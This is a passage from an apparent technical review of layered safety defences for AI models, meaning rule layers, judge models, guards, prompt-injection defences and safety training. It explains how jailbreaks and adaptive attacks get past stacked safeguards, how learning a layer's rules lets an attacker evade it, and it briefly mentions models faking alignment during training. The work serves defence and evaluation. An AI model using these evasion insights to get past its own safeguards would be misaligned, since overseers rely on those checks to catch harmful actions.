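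This is good evidence that a rule layer adds more to a judge than a second judge does, but the rules and the judge are probably not quite independent. Yang's test for independence failed, mostly because there were too few joint misses to settle the question. Combining the three collections of test actions also overstates how much the rules add. Of the 75 actions the rules missed, 46 came from a collection about cloud systems, which they weren't written for. Within collections, the odds that a judge missed an action were 1.7 to 4 times as high when the rules had missed it, though none of these differences was significant. In the largest collection, the rules plus a judge were worth 1.66 to 1.82 layers, and two judges were worth 1.24 to 1.46.

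The three collections may also favor the rules, because Yang's project developed the rules, assembled the collections, and used one of them for tuning. On 558 shell scripts from another team, where every gate missed most cases, the rule pairs were only about halfway between their floor and full independence. They still did better than the judge pairs, which were less than a fifth of the way.

### Better layers that add nothing

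To compare what a team with three judges could add, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the three judges let through and the new layer catches. Choosing three judges from four gives four possible stacks, which let through 98 actions in total.

| Layer added | Missed alone | Caught, of the 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
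| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge are about equally accurate alone, but the rules catch four times as many of the dangerous actions that the other judges miss. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but added no coverage to the combined system. They caught 15 more dangerous actions on the cloud collection, but each of the four judges had already caught all 15.

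People who improve a layer usually work on the cases it misses, but another layer easily catches many of those. A team would do better to start from the cases that the whole stack lets through. The table doesn't show the extra false alarms each layer would cause, which a team also needs to know before choosing.

### When a gate asks for a human

The gates can also return "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 returned it for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other gates for between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 was easily the best judge if a review counts as a catch, missing only 1.4% of dangerous actions, but its miss rate rises to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the judges, if a review counts as a miss.

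Yang lists five conclusions that depend on this choice:

- whether GPT-5.5 is the most accurate judge
- whether its misses overlap less with those of the other judges
- whether stacks with rules beat stacks of two judges in all 12 comparisons on one collection, or only in 6
- whether adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges catches 21 more actions or 13
- how much there is to gain from mixing companies

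Yang calls all five cases reversals, which slightly overstates the result because some are only changes in size. But in every case, counting reviews as catches made GPT-5.5 look better.

Neither rule is right in general. An escalation is a catch if somebody reviews the action promptly and well, and a miss if nobody does and the action goes ahead. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so reported every result both ways, which seems right for anyone who hasn't measured their reviewers. Otherwise, a team could choose a layer mainly because it passes difficult decisions to someone else.

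### Difficulty or a shared weakness?

Two judges might miss the same action because it is hard for any gate to judge, or because language models share a particular weakness. It would be useful to know which, because a new kind of layer should help with a weakness of language models but may do no better on actions that are hard for any gate.

Yang tried to separate the effect of difficult actions from that of shared blind spots by giving each action a difficulty score, equal to the share of the other gates that missed it. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on which gates supplied the score and how reviews were counted. The range is this wide because the only measure of difficulty comes from the gates themselves. If all the gates share a blind spot, every action in it will look difficult.

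Yang also checked whether judges share a weakness to commands disguised by encoding or indirection. Disguised commands defeated two judges at once less often than other commands of similar difficulty, which is the opposite of what a shared weakness would produce, but too few disguised commands got past both judges to settle the question. A team can choose a layer without settling it, by running the candidate on the actions that got through and seeing what it catches.

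### Pairings that raise or balance refusals

A new layer also affects harmless users. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied defences that change the model or its prompt, using LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. It measured how likely the model was to refuse harmful and harmless requests, with and without each defence. Safety reminders and safety training mostly made the model more likely to refuse both kinds of request, an effect the paper calls *safety shift*. Methods that rewrite the request mostly widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which the paper calls *harmfulness discrimination*.

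Combining two safety-shift defences made the model safer but less helpful. Combining two rewriting methods made it more willing to answer harmless requests. Mixing the two kinds gave the best balance, with more refusals of harmful requests and no more refusals of harmless ones. (Confusingly, the paper calls combinations of the same kind "inter-mechanism" and mixed ones "intra-mechanism".)

The individual effects were modest. With the larger model, on one of the two test sets, putting example refusals in the prompt raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 30% to 52% and lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 96% to 92%. Asking the model to analyse the user's intention first, without the example refusals, gave 26% and 97%, so it didn't make the model safer. These averages don't show whether two defences miss the same requests. They are more useful for predicting over-refusal.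 A team whose system already refuses too much shouldn't add another reminder.

### A second input defence or an output check

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares two layers that can be added to *spotlighting*. Spotlighting puts markers around the user's message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. One added layer is a second input defence, a *self-reminder* of the model's safety obligations. The other is a critic that checks the output. The critic is the same model, which rereads its answer in a fresh context without the user's message.

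The evaluation used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench to test the defences, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with another language model as the attacker, which had up to ten attempts. It also used 250 safe questions that resemble harmful ones to measure over-refusal.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success, fixed → adaptive | Qwen: over-refusal | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success, fixed → adaptive | Llama: over-refusal |
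|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% → 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% → 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% → 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% → 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% → 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Both, plus the critic | 9.7% → 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% → 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Qwen with fixed prompts, adding the self-reminder to spotlighting lowered the attack success rate only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Adding the critic then lowered it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both input defences depend on the model following an instruction while it processes the attacker's text, whereas the critic never receives that text.

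The explanation is plausible, but one piece of evidence for it is weaker than it looks. On Qwen, the adaptive attacker beat the self-reminder on 73% of the requests where it beat spotlighting. But it beat the self-reminder on 60% of all requests, so we would expect an overlap of about 60% even if the two defences failed independently. The correlation φ is only about 0.3. The attacker also wrote separate prompts for each defence, so the overlap is in topics, not prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues isolated the critic's contribution only for fixed prompts, so we don't know how much of the advantage under adaptive attack comes from the critic.

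The critic still seems worth including. It caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, while the input defences and the model itself caused the rest. Using the critic without the input defences might therefore work better for some products, but the paper doesn't test that combination.

An earlier version of the design shows how a team can accidentally make layers fail together. To spare harmless users the input defences, Bayoumi and colleagues first had a classifier decide which requests needed them. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. When the classifier missed a harmful request, none of the input defences ran, so one mistake disabled several layers. The researchers removed the classifier.

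Testing with fixed prompts can also lead to choosing the wrong layer. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good against fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker succeeded nearly twice as often against spotlighting.

A layer can also differ from a guard in what it reads. Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate guard with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the target's internal activations. The combination did better on stored jailbreaks than either part alone, which suggests that the two detect different signs of harm. The probe also adds very little compute, because it reuses activations the target has already computed. Their final system, which has a probe in both of its stages, was the most robust they tested in over 1,700 hours of attacks by people. It differed from the earlier systems in several ways, so we can't attribute its robustness to the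 probes alone.

### Training methods with the same weaknesses

The target model's own refusals come from training, and developers often apply several training methods. Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether these methods count as separate layers.

They compare seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Three methods have almost the same weaknesses: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. The last two are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems.

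Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai's table, debate should still work if the model is deceptive, and representation engineering should still work under most of the conditions that make debate fail. Both may still fail if good behaviour in training generalises badly to new situations.

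Dung and Mai call this theoretical analysis exploratory. The table records whether they judge that each weakness exists, not how likely it is to matter, and it concerns catastrophic failures of advanced systems more than ordinary jailbreaks. Still, the analysis is a reason not to count two rounds of similar safety training as two layers.

### Choosing the next layer

Yang advises choosing candidates that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled stack. Together with the other results, this suggests the following procedure.

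1. Run the current stack and collect the harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Include requests from an attacker who adapts, and set half of the collection aside.
2. List candidates that differ from the existing layers in what they read and how they decide. Ghanem gives a useful checklist of what two components may share: training data, a common ancestor model, training procedure or vendor, surrounding tools, type of method, and the standard they check against. A different vendor's model may still have learned from much the same data.
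3. Run each candidate on the collected requests, in exactly the form it would receive them in the pipeline, and count what it catches. Decide beforehand how to count escalations.
4. Run each candidate on harmless requests that the current stack answers, and count how many it would block.
5. Pick the candidate that catches the most within the limit on over-refusal, and repeat both counts on fresh requests, including the half set aside, since the winner's first score will usually be too high.

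The counts will often be small. If the stack lets through 30 requests and the candidate catches 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate on such requests runs from 31% to 69%. A candidate that catches 18 isn't clearly better than one that catches 15, and the team might reasonably choose between them on cost or over-refusal.

If no candidate layer catches many of the remaining requests, those requests may be hard for every available layer to detect. A team could then restrict what the product accepts, for example by refusing code from new accounts, instead of adding another layer that misses the same requests.

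The procedure guarantees little against an attacker who looks for requests that every layer misses. Yang's five gates together missed 2 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 0.4%, but an attacker who works out what those two have in common can send only actions like them. Evading even one layer can undo much of the benefit of using different layers. Anyone who learns the 174 rules can write a command that matches none of them, which raises the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus from 1.3% to 10.5%, the rate for Opus alone, even if the attacker does nothing to evade Opus.

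The attacker may not need to understand the layers. In a test on 100 requests, Bayoumi and colleagues hid Qwen's replies from their attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. It still got past the full layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 with fixed prompts.

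## Testing the assembled pipeline

Components interact when their combined behavior differs from what their separate measurements predict. To find an interaction, a team has to measure the whole pipeline and compare the result with what would be expected if the components didn't affect one another. That expectation is easy to get wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an unusually careful test of seven safeguards, but I think one of its two main results has a simpler explanation than interaction.

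### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate the *behaviour*, which is what the attacker wants (such as instructions for forging a prescription), from the *prompt*, the exact text the attacker sends. With two guards in front of a model, a tester can then measure three things.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each guard separately, with prompts written to beat that guard, and compare which behaviours got through | Behaviour-level co-vulnerability |
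| Joint failure | Send the same prompts to both guards, and count how often both miss | Prompt-level co-failure |
| Pipeline breach rate | Attack both guards running together | Assembled-stack residual |

Suppose a prompt written as a story gets the prescription request past guard A, and a prompt in classical Chinese gets it past guard B. The guards share a vulnerability, because the same request got past each of them. But if guard B catches the story and guard A catches the Chinese prompt, neither prompt gets past both guards.

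The pipeline breach rate could still be high or low. An attacker who faces both guards might find a story in classical Chinese that gets past both, or there may be no such prompt. Attackers who faced one guard at a time had no reason to look for one. If one component rewrites the text, the next one no longer receives the prompt it was tested on, so even a measured joint failure rate may not apply to the pipeline.

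### Seven safeguards and three attacks

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because they couldn't measure how failures overlap if there were hardly any. They repeated the study on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more.

They used 100 harmful behaviours and three kinds of attack. The plain attack sends the harmful request unchanged. The suffix attack adds the same string of odd-looking text to every request. The fluent attack is a genetic search that builds prompts from a pool of 30 ordinary-sounding sentences, keeps the prompts that make the target most likely to begin a compliant answer, and recombines them for 30 generations. The search is tailored to each safeguard and looks for prompts that the safeguard lets through. They ran it three times against each safeguard, with different random seeds.

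The table gives the results on Vicuna. Two safeguards have no block rates because they change how the target answers and never block a prompt.

| Safeguard | How it works | Blocks: plain | Blocks: suffix | Blocks: fluent | Fluent attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text the target finds improbable | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual-looking text, without using a model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
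| Early-layer probe | Reads the target's activations near the input | 21% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the target's activations halfway through | 89% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Guard | An 8B model that classifies prompts and answers | 98% | 98% | 96% | 3% |
| Priming prompt | A system prompt that encourages refusals | | | | 75% |
| Aggregator | Queries the target with four garbled copies of the prompt and takes a vote | | | | 65% |

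The likelihood filter blocked every suffix attack but no fluent attacks, so its block rate depends mostly on which attack is used. The middle-layer probe looks like a good detector on plain requests, but the search lowered its scores so far that the probe blocked nothing.

Only the guard made a large difference to the fluent attack, which uses a genetic search. The guard did worse against the attack mentioned earlier in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. Where only one of the two attacks got past the guard, the rewriting model did so in 55 attempts and the genetic search in 6.

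### How repeatable is the attack?

When the fluent search ran separately against two safeguards, it tended to succeed on the same behaviours. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. One possible explanation is that these safeguards share a weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by running the same search three times against the undefended model and comparing each pair of runs. The φ values were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.62. Repeated attacks on the undefended model therefore agree about as much as attacks on two different safeguards. Only five pairs of safeguards were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

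Much of the agreement arises because some behaviours are easier to get out of Vicuna than others. When the researchers controlled for how often each behaviour got through with no defence in place, the average φ for those 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

This is a valuable control that studies of overlapping failures should copy, but we learn less from it about the safeguards themselves. Of the six safeguards other than the guard, five left attack success almost unchanged, so comparing attacks on two of them is close to comparing two attacks on the bare model. We would expect φ to be near 0.62 whatever the safeguards have in common. The stack also has no layer of handwritten rules, which Yang found fail on different inputs from model judges.

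The number of runs also matters. On Llama 2, the first two undefended runs agreed at φ = 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. The third run agreed with the first two at only 0.24 and 0.17, and that result no longer held. The attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 behaviours, so different outcomes on a few of them changed φ a lot.

### Sending every safeguard the same prompts

To measure joint failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight searches (one for each safeguard and one with no safeguard) and sent all of them to every safeguard on Vicuna and to the undefended model.

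The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had φ = 1.00, the worst possible value for a pair, because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed every prompt to the target, which gave its usual answer, so they failed on exactly the same ones. The token-anomaly check blocked 7 and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. These four of the seven safeguards therefore left the pipeline almost unchanged, and the correlations among them are not evidence of how they detect harm.

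This is easy to spot by comparing each safeguard's results with the undefended results, because a safeguard that does nothing would match them exactly (φ = 1.00). The priming prompt had φ = 0.65, the aggregator 0.44 and the guard 0.07.

On Llama 2, a team that compared block rates would have kept the middle-layer probe instead of the more useful token-anomaly check. The probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but its φ with the undefended model was still 0.965, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.52, so it stopped many prompts that would have worked.

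Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this test only once per target, so small differences in these values may be noise.

### Did the six-layer stack do worse than its parts predict?

The pipeline breach rate was measured by attacking assembled stacks directly. Each result was compared with a predicted rate, the share of behaviours that got through every member of the stack when each was attacked separately.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted | Measured | Best member alone |
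|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The first five stacks each did 7 to 10 percentage points worse than predicted, and every gap was statistically significant. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between members, which they say cannot be detected by measuring each member separately.

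I doubt that explanation, because the prediction is biased low even if the members don't interact. A behaviour counts towards the prediction only if it gets through in every one of several separate searches. Each search is partly random, so it sometimes fails on a behaviour that would have got through on another run. The measured figure comes from a single search, so a behaviour has to get through only once to count.

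We can estimate the size of this effect from the undefended runs. Each succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, and they agreed at φ = 0.62, so the share on which two runs both succeed is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

If we treated two attacks on the bare model as attacks on two safeguards, we would predict that this "stack" lets through 67%, but attacking it would give 74%. The 7-point gap would appear even though there are no safeguards to interact. The predictions for three of the four pairs are also close to 67%.

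The prediction for the fourth pair is lower because the pair includes the aggregator, where attacks are less repeatable (φ = 0.42). Two separate attacks on the aggregator alone would both succeed on only about 52% of behaviours, compared with 65% for one attack.

The share of behaviours on which six undefended runs would all succeed depends on how difficulty varies between behaviours. The difficulty model that Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted to their data implies about 48%. A different standard model, a beta distribution matched to φ = 0.62, gives 56%. Under either model, the six-layer prediction of 47% is roughly what we would get from attacking an undefended model six times.

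The pair in the first row is the clearest case. Neither the likelihood filter nor the token-anomaly check blocked any fluent prompts, so the assembled pair should behave like the bare model. It did, with 72% for the pair and 74% for the bare model, so the prediction of 65% is the figure that needs explaining.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the randomness of the search and used it to judge the correlations between pairs, but they didn't apply it to this comparison. The Llama 2 result has the same problem. The six-layer stack let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. But two undefended runs that each succeed on 15% of behaviours would both succeed on only about 6%, and six runs would all succeed on even fewer.

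The comparison can't detect interactions, though they may account for part of the gaps. A team that intersects separate attack results will still get a number that makes its stack look safer than it is.

Comparing each combination with its best member avoids the bias, because both figures come from single searches. None of the four pairs beat its better member. The six-layer stack let through 57% of attempts, and the aggregator alone let through 65%. The other five members may therefore have helped a little, although a simple test that treats all attempts as independent gives p ≈ 0.06.

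### Harmless requests that only the whole stack refuses

The result for harmless requests is much more convincing. Nobody searches for a harmless prompt that gets through, so lucky finds can't bias the prediction. The members' separate refusals predicted a refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled stack of seven refused 83%. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same 100 harmless prompts throughout, so they could see which prompts accounted for the gap. The stack refused every prompt that any member refused, and 23 more that no member refused alone.

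The gap was identical in all three replicates, but they used the same prompts, so they amount to one measurement on 100 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of extra refusals is about 16% to 32%. Random variation in wording can't plausibly explain 23 changes in one direction and none in the other.

The explanation lies in the two safeguards that change how the target answers. The target refused 39% of the harmless prompts with the priming prompt alone and 20% with the aggregator alone, compared with 8% with no safeguards. Suppose a harmless question gets an answer under either safeguard alone. The priming prompt makes the target more likely to refuse but leaves the question intact. With the aggregator, the target receives garbled copies of the question but no special instruction to refuse, so it answers most of them. When both are on, the target receives garbled copies along with instructions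 that encourage refusal. If it refuses most of the copies, the vote returns a refusal.

Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes then read activations from an altered generation, but in the order they describe, the probes read the raw prompt before either of these safeguards acts. The guard isn't necessary for the effect. Without it, the stack refused 82% of the prompts, compared with the 56% predicted from its members. This leaves the priming prompt and the aggregator as the likely cause. A team could confirm this by running the same harmless prompts with neither switched on, with each on alone, and with both on.

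The stack's refusal rate is higher than the 81% we would get if its components refused independently. On a harder set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398.

### Switching defences on and off

A test with every combination of components can locate an interaction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, did this for defences that protect AI agents against prompt injection. One of their stacks has four members:

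- Spotlighting marks untrusted text.
- PromptArmor neutralises suspicious text.
- TaskShield checks proposed actions against the user's request.
- CommandSans removes text that looks like a command.

The table gives the share of 40 harmless tasks that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed under all 16 combinations.

| | Neither of these | TaskShield | CommandSans | TaskShield and CommandSans |
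|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of these | 80% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Spotlighting | 67.5% | 72.5% | 20% | 10% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% | 62.5% | 70% | 22.5% |
| Spotlighting and PromptArmor | 57.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 5% |

If y is the completion rate, the interaction between two defences is

y(both) − y(first only) − y(second only) + y(neither)

For Spotlighting and CommandSans, that is 20 − 67.5 − 72.5 + 80 = −40 points. If the drops from each defense simply added up, the agent would still complete 60% of tasks, but it completed only 20%. With 40 tasks per combination, the margin of error is about 27 points if we treat the results as independent, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. For TaskShield and CommandSans, the same sum is zero.

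The execution records show that the failure came from the markers Spotlighting adds to text. CommandSans ignores any text shorter than eight characters, which normally protects short items such as names and titles. Spotlighting's eight-character marker makes those items long enough for CommandSans to process. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. Spotlighting marked both words, CommandSans removed "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran first, the agent copied the title correctly. In another task, Spotlighting added a marker to the file number "3", and the file system reported that no such file existed.

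Testing defences only in pairs would have missed some of these interactions. Task completion was at least 50% with any two of PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans, but only 22.5% with all three. By contrast, adding PromptArmor to Spotlighting and CommandSans raised completion from 20% to 52.5%. Effects among three defences are harder to establish with 40 tasks, so I would treat their exact sizes with caution.

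Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the full stack's 38 failed tasks to interactions between defences and 6 to a single defence. With the full stack, two other models completed 47.5% and 50% of tasks, compared with 77.5% and 82.5% without defences. Those losses are large, but Gemini's completion rate fell much lower, to 5%, with malformed tool calls as the most common symptom. Much of Gemini's drop probably depends on how it handles altered text.

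No fixed attack succeeded against the broken stack, so attack results alone would have made it look like the best one. A simpler pair of components, which marks the boundaries of outside text and limits the available tools, let through 0.4% of attacks and completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. When the researchers wrote attacks for each complete stack, both stacks let through 8% of them.

Safety components can combine well. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences and selected combinations that preserved answer quality. A pair of input guards cut attack success by 82% on average, a pair of output guards cut it by 84%, and all four together cut it by 95%. That is only slightly below the roughly 97% expected if the pairs failed independently. The pairs lowered answer quality by 7.0% and 7.4% separately, but by only 7.8% together.

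On two newer models, the same four guards still cut attack success by 92% and 96%, but wrongful refusals rose from zero to 8.0% and 7.2% on a set of harmless questions chosen to sound alarming. These defences mostly inspect text without changing it, which may be why they combine well. However, Luo and Han chose attacks based on their success against undefended models, so the results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the combination. They also selected the best defences for each stage separately, which they acknowledge could miss a better combination if the stages interact.

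### Checking the grader

The method used to judge whether answers are harmful can affect the test results more than the defence does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, graded the same attacks with several methods. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored how useful the answers were. On one target, 31 of the 50 selected responses had only translated the request back into English.

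Even a good grader is noisy. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical text to the same grader twice, with its randomness set to zero, the verdict changed 4.7% of the time. They therefore graded every response five times and took the majority verdict. When they repeated this process on the same responses, the two sets of majority verdicts agreed at φ = 0.93, compared with 0.62 for separate runs of the attack. The attack's search thus added much more variation than the grader did.

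The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly because they were harmful. A second grader judged 167 of these to be successful attacks. Counting each refusal to grade as a safe answer would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards.

One of the study's two authors then labeled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and counted 494 successful attacks where the grader had counted 402. This suggests that the grader undercounted successful attacks, but the difference isn't an error rate for the whole study, because most of these responses were difficult for the grader and the labeler was an author. The conclusions about pairs of safeguards stayed the same under the human labels.

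Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report in *The Great Pretender* that relying on a single verdict overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points. But their standard of comparison is very strict, since it counts an attack as successful only if it is judged successful in all ten verdicts. An answer judged harmful in nine of ten verdicts is probably harmful, so a majority is a better rule for a safety test.

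Published comparisons of graders reach different conclusions about how reliable they are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human labels and found consistently strong agreement for three. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many graders did little better than guessing on outputs produced under attack, though this depended on which model had produced them. A team should label a sample of its own pipeline's outputs to check a grader, rather than rely on the grader's published accuracy.

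Grading errors matter even more for a best-of-suite rate, because one false alarm is enough to count a request as broken. If a grader wrongly calls 2% of safe answers harmful and the errors are independent, a system that resists all eleven attacks would appear to fail on about 20% of requests.

### A test plan

The plan below is for a team that has assembled a pipeline like the one with a decoder, guard and reguard.

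1. **Fix the configuration.** Write down the order of the components, the exact models and their instructions, and change only one thing between tests. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what defences cost an agent with a long-term memory. An earlier version of the study had blamed one defence for a 4.4-point loss of accuracy. It had also used a different model for that test, and the change of model turned out to account for 2.9 of the points.

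2. **Choose the combinations.** Always include the target with no defences. With four optional components, there are 16 combinations, which is manageable. With seven there are 128, so a team could test the bare target, each component alone, the full pipeline, and the full pipeline with each component removed in turn, for a total of 16. Some combinations make no sense, such as a reguard without a decoder, which would screen the same text twice.

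3. **Replay the same prompts through every combination.** Save harmful prompts from earlier attacks, including some written against the full pipeline. Replaying them removes the luck of the search. On Llama 2, the fluent attack succeeded on 50% of behaviours against the aggregator and 15% undefended, as if the safeguard had made the model far less safe. But the undefended model also gave harmful answers to 42% of the prompts written against the aggregator, so most of the difference came from the prompts.

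4. **Replay harmless requests too.** Count the requests that the full pipeline refuses and no component refuses alone. This number needs no assumption about correlation, and it should be zero if the components don't interact. If it is zero in 300 requests, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Use ordinary traffic as well as provocative requests, since a pipeline that already refuses 90% of a test set has little room to get worse.

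5. **Attack the full pipeline afresh.** Replayed prompts can reveal interactions, but they can't show what an attacker who adapts will achieve, and researchers have already beaten safeguard pipelines with staged attacks. Use at least two different kinds of attack and give every combination the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues saw one attack go from 32 points ahead of another to 50 points behind when they changed how many tries each had and how it searched. The attacks also need enough time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against relying on fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, and its attacker needed 300 to do its worst against Claude.

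6. **Repeat each attack at least three times, including the one on the bare target.** If the team wants to predict the pipeline's breach rate from separate attacks on six components, it should also run six attacks on the bare target and intersect those. Any gap that appears there too is no evidence of interaction. A component that never acts is another useful check on noise. One of Bhowmik's defences blocked nothing at all, yet accuracy on one conversation still moved by 9 points.

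7. **Check the grader.** Grade each response several times, keep refusals to grade separate from safe verdicts, and have people label a sample from every combination without knowing which one it came from.

8. **Log what each component receives and returns.** When Bhowmik first stacked four defences, one of them lost access to the memory it was supposed to filter. The program crashed, so the mistake was obvious. If the defence had failed silently, the results might have looked normal.

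9. **Start each test in a fresh session.** In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), limits on usage appeared to stop leaks of sensitive information, which they weren't designed to do. The tests ran one after another in a single session, and the protection was a side effect of rate limits.

Tests that remove one component are often the most useful for deciding which components to keep. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an output filter alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Without the filter, the other defences together let some leaks through, though none was severe. A team with those results could reasonably keep the filter and drop most of the other defences.

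The results apply only to the combination of components tested. When Zhang and colleagues removed the restating step from the decoder, with the reguard off, the best-of-suite rate fell from 78% to 58% with Llama Guard 3 but rose from 71% to 82% with GuardReasoner-VL. Anyone who tested the decoder with only one of these guards would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether to keep the restating step with the other.

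## Rechecking after a model or defence changes

A team that has tested its pipeline will soon want to change it, perhaps because the guard's developer releases a new version or somebody asks the company to delete their personal data from the target model. Repeating every test after each change takes a lot of work. Contracts should make some of this retesting unnecessary, because a new component can replace an old one if it refines the old contract, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less.

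The rule is harder to apply to protections trained into the target. If a company trains the target to refuse harmful requests and later to forget personal data, both rounds change the same weights, with no interface between them. The second round replaces the first model, so the algebra for components that run together, M₁ ∩ M₂, doesn't apply. The team instead has to check whether the new model keeps the old one's guarantees.

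### Training a second defence on top of the first

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested this with six defences.

| Defence | Risk | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Safety | Makes safe answers more likely than unsafe ones |
| CAT | Safety | Keeps answers safe while an optimiser distorts the numbers that represent the prompt |
| NPO | Privacy | Makes the answers to be forgotten less likely |
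| RMU | Privacy | Scrambles the model's internal representation of what it should forget |
| Unbias | Fairness | Removes stereotyped associations |
| Task vector | Fairness | Trains a copy to be more biased, then subtracts that change from the model |

The six models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had about 1 to 8 billion parameters. All were first trained on facts about invented authors, so that the privacy defences had something to remove. On each model, the researchers tried all 24 ordered pairs of defences that target different risks, or 144 sequences in total.

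Safety risk is the share of 404 harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Privacy risk measures how well the model still predicts the answers it should forget. Fairness risk measures how strongly the model prefers either stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences.

The *relative regression rate* is the risk regained divided by the risk first removed. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the scores for the first risk at the start, after the first defence and after the second, then

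RRR = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁)

A rate of 0 means the first defence's gain is intact, and a rate of 1 means the second defence has undone all of it. A negative rate means the second defence lowered the first risk further.

On Llama 3.2 1B, DPO lowered safety risk from 0.6535 to 0.4670. NPO then cut privacy risk from 0.7012 to 0.0562, but safety risk rose to 0.5095. This increase of 0.0425 reversed about 23% of DPO's 0.1865 reduction in safety risk, adding about 17 harmful answers on the 404 prompts.

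Of the 144 sequences, 57 showed a conflict, meaning that the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but the risk targeted by the first defence rose. That first risk fell further in 81 sequences and didn't change in 6, so a second defence strengthened the earlier protection more often than it weakened it. The researchers trained each sequence only once, so another run might give different results. In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence undid less than 5% of the first one's gain, which could easily be chance.

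CAT weakened the earlier fairness defence in all 12 sequences where it followed one, undoing 19% to 72% of the gain, which looks too regular to be chance. Its learning rate was 10 to 200 times those of the other defences. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between methods, but CAT may have changed the weights so much that it overwrote the earlier training. That would also explain why it did little harm to the privacy defences, since overwriting helps a model forget. On Llama 3.2 1B, CAT alone cut privacy risk from 0.70 to 0.14.

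The same sequence of defences can help one model and hurt another, as the guardrails did in the simulated power plant. When NPO followed DPO, safety risk rose from 0.405 to 0.519 on Gemma 2 2B but fell from 0.267 to 0.144 on Gemma 7B.

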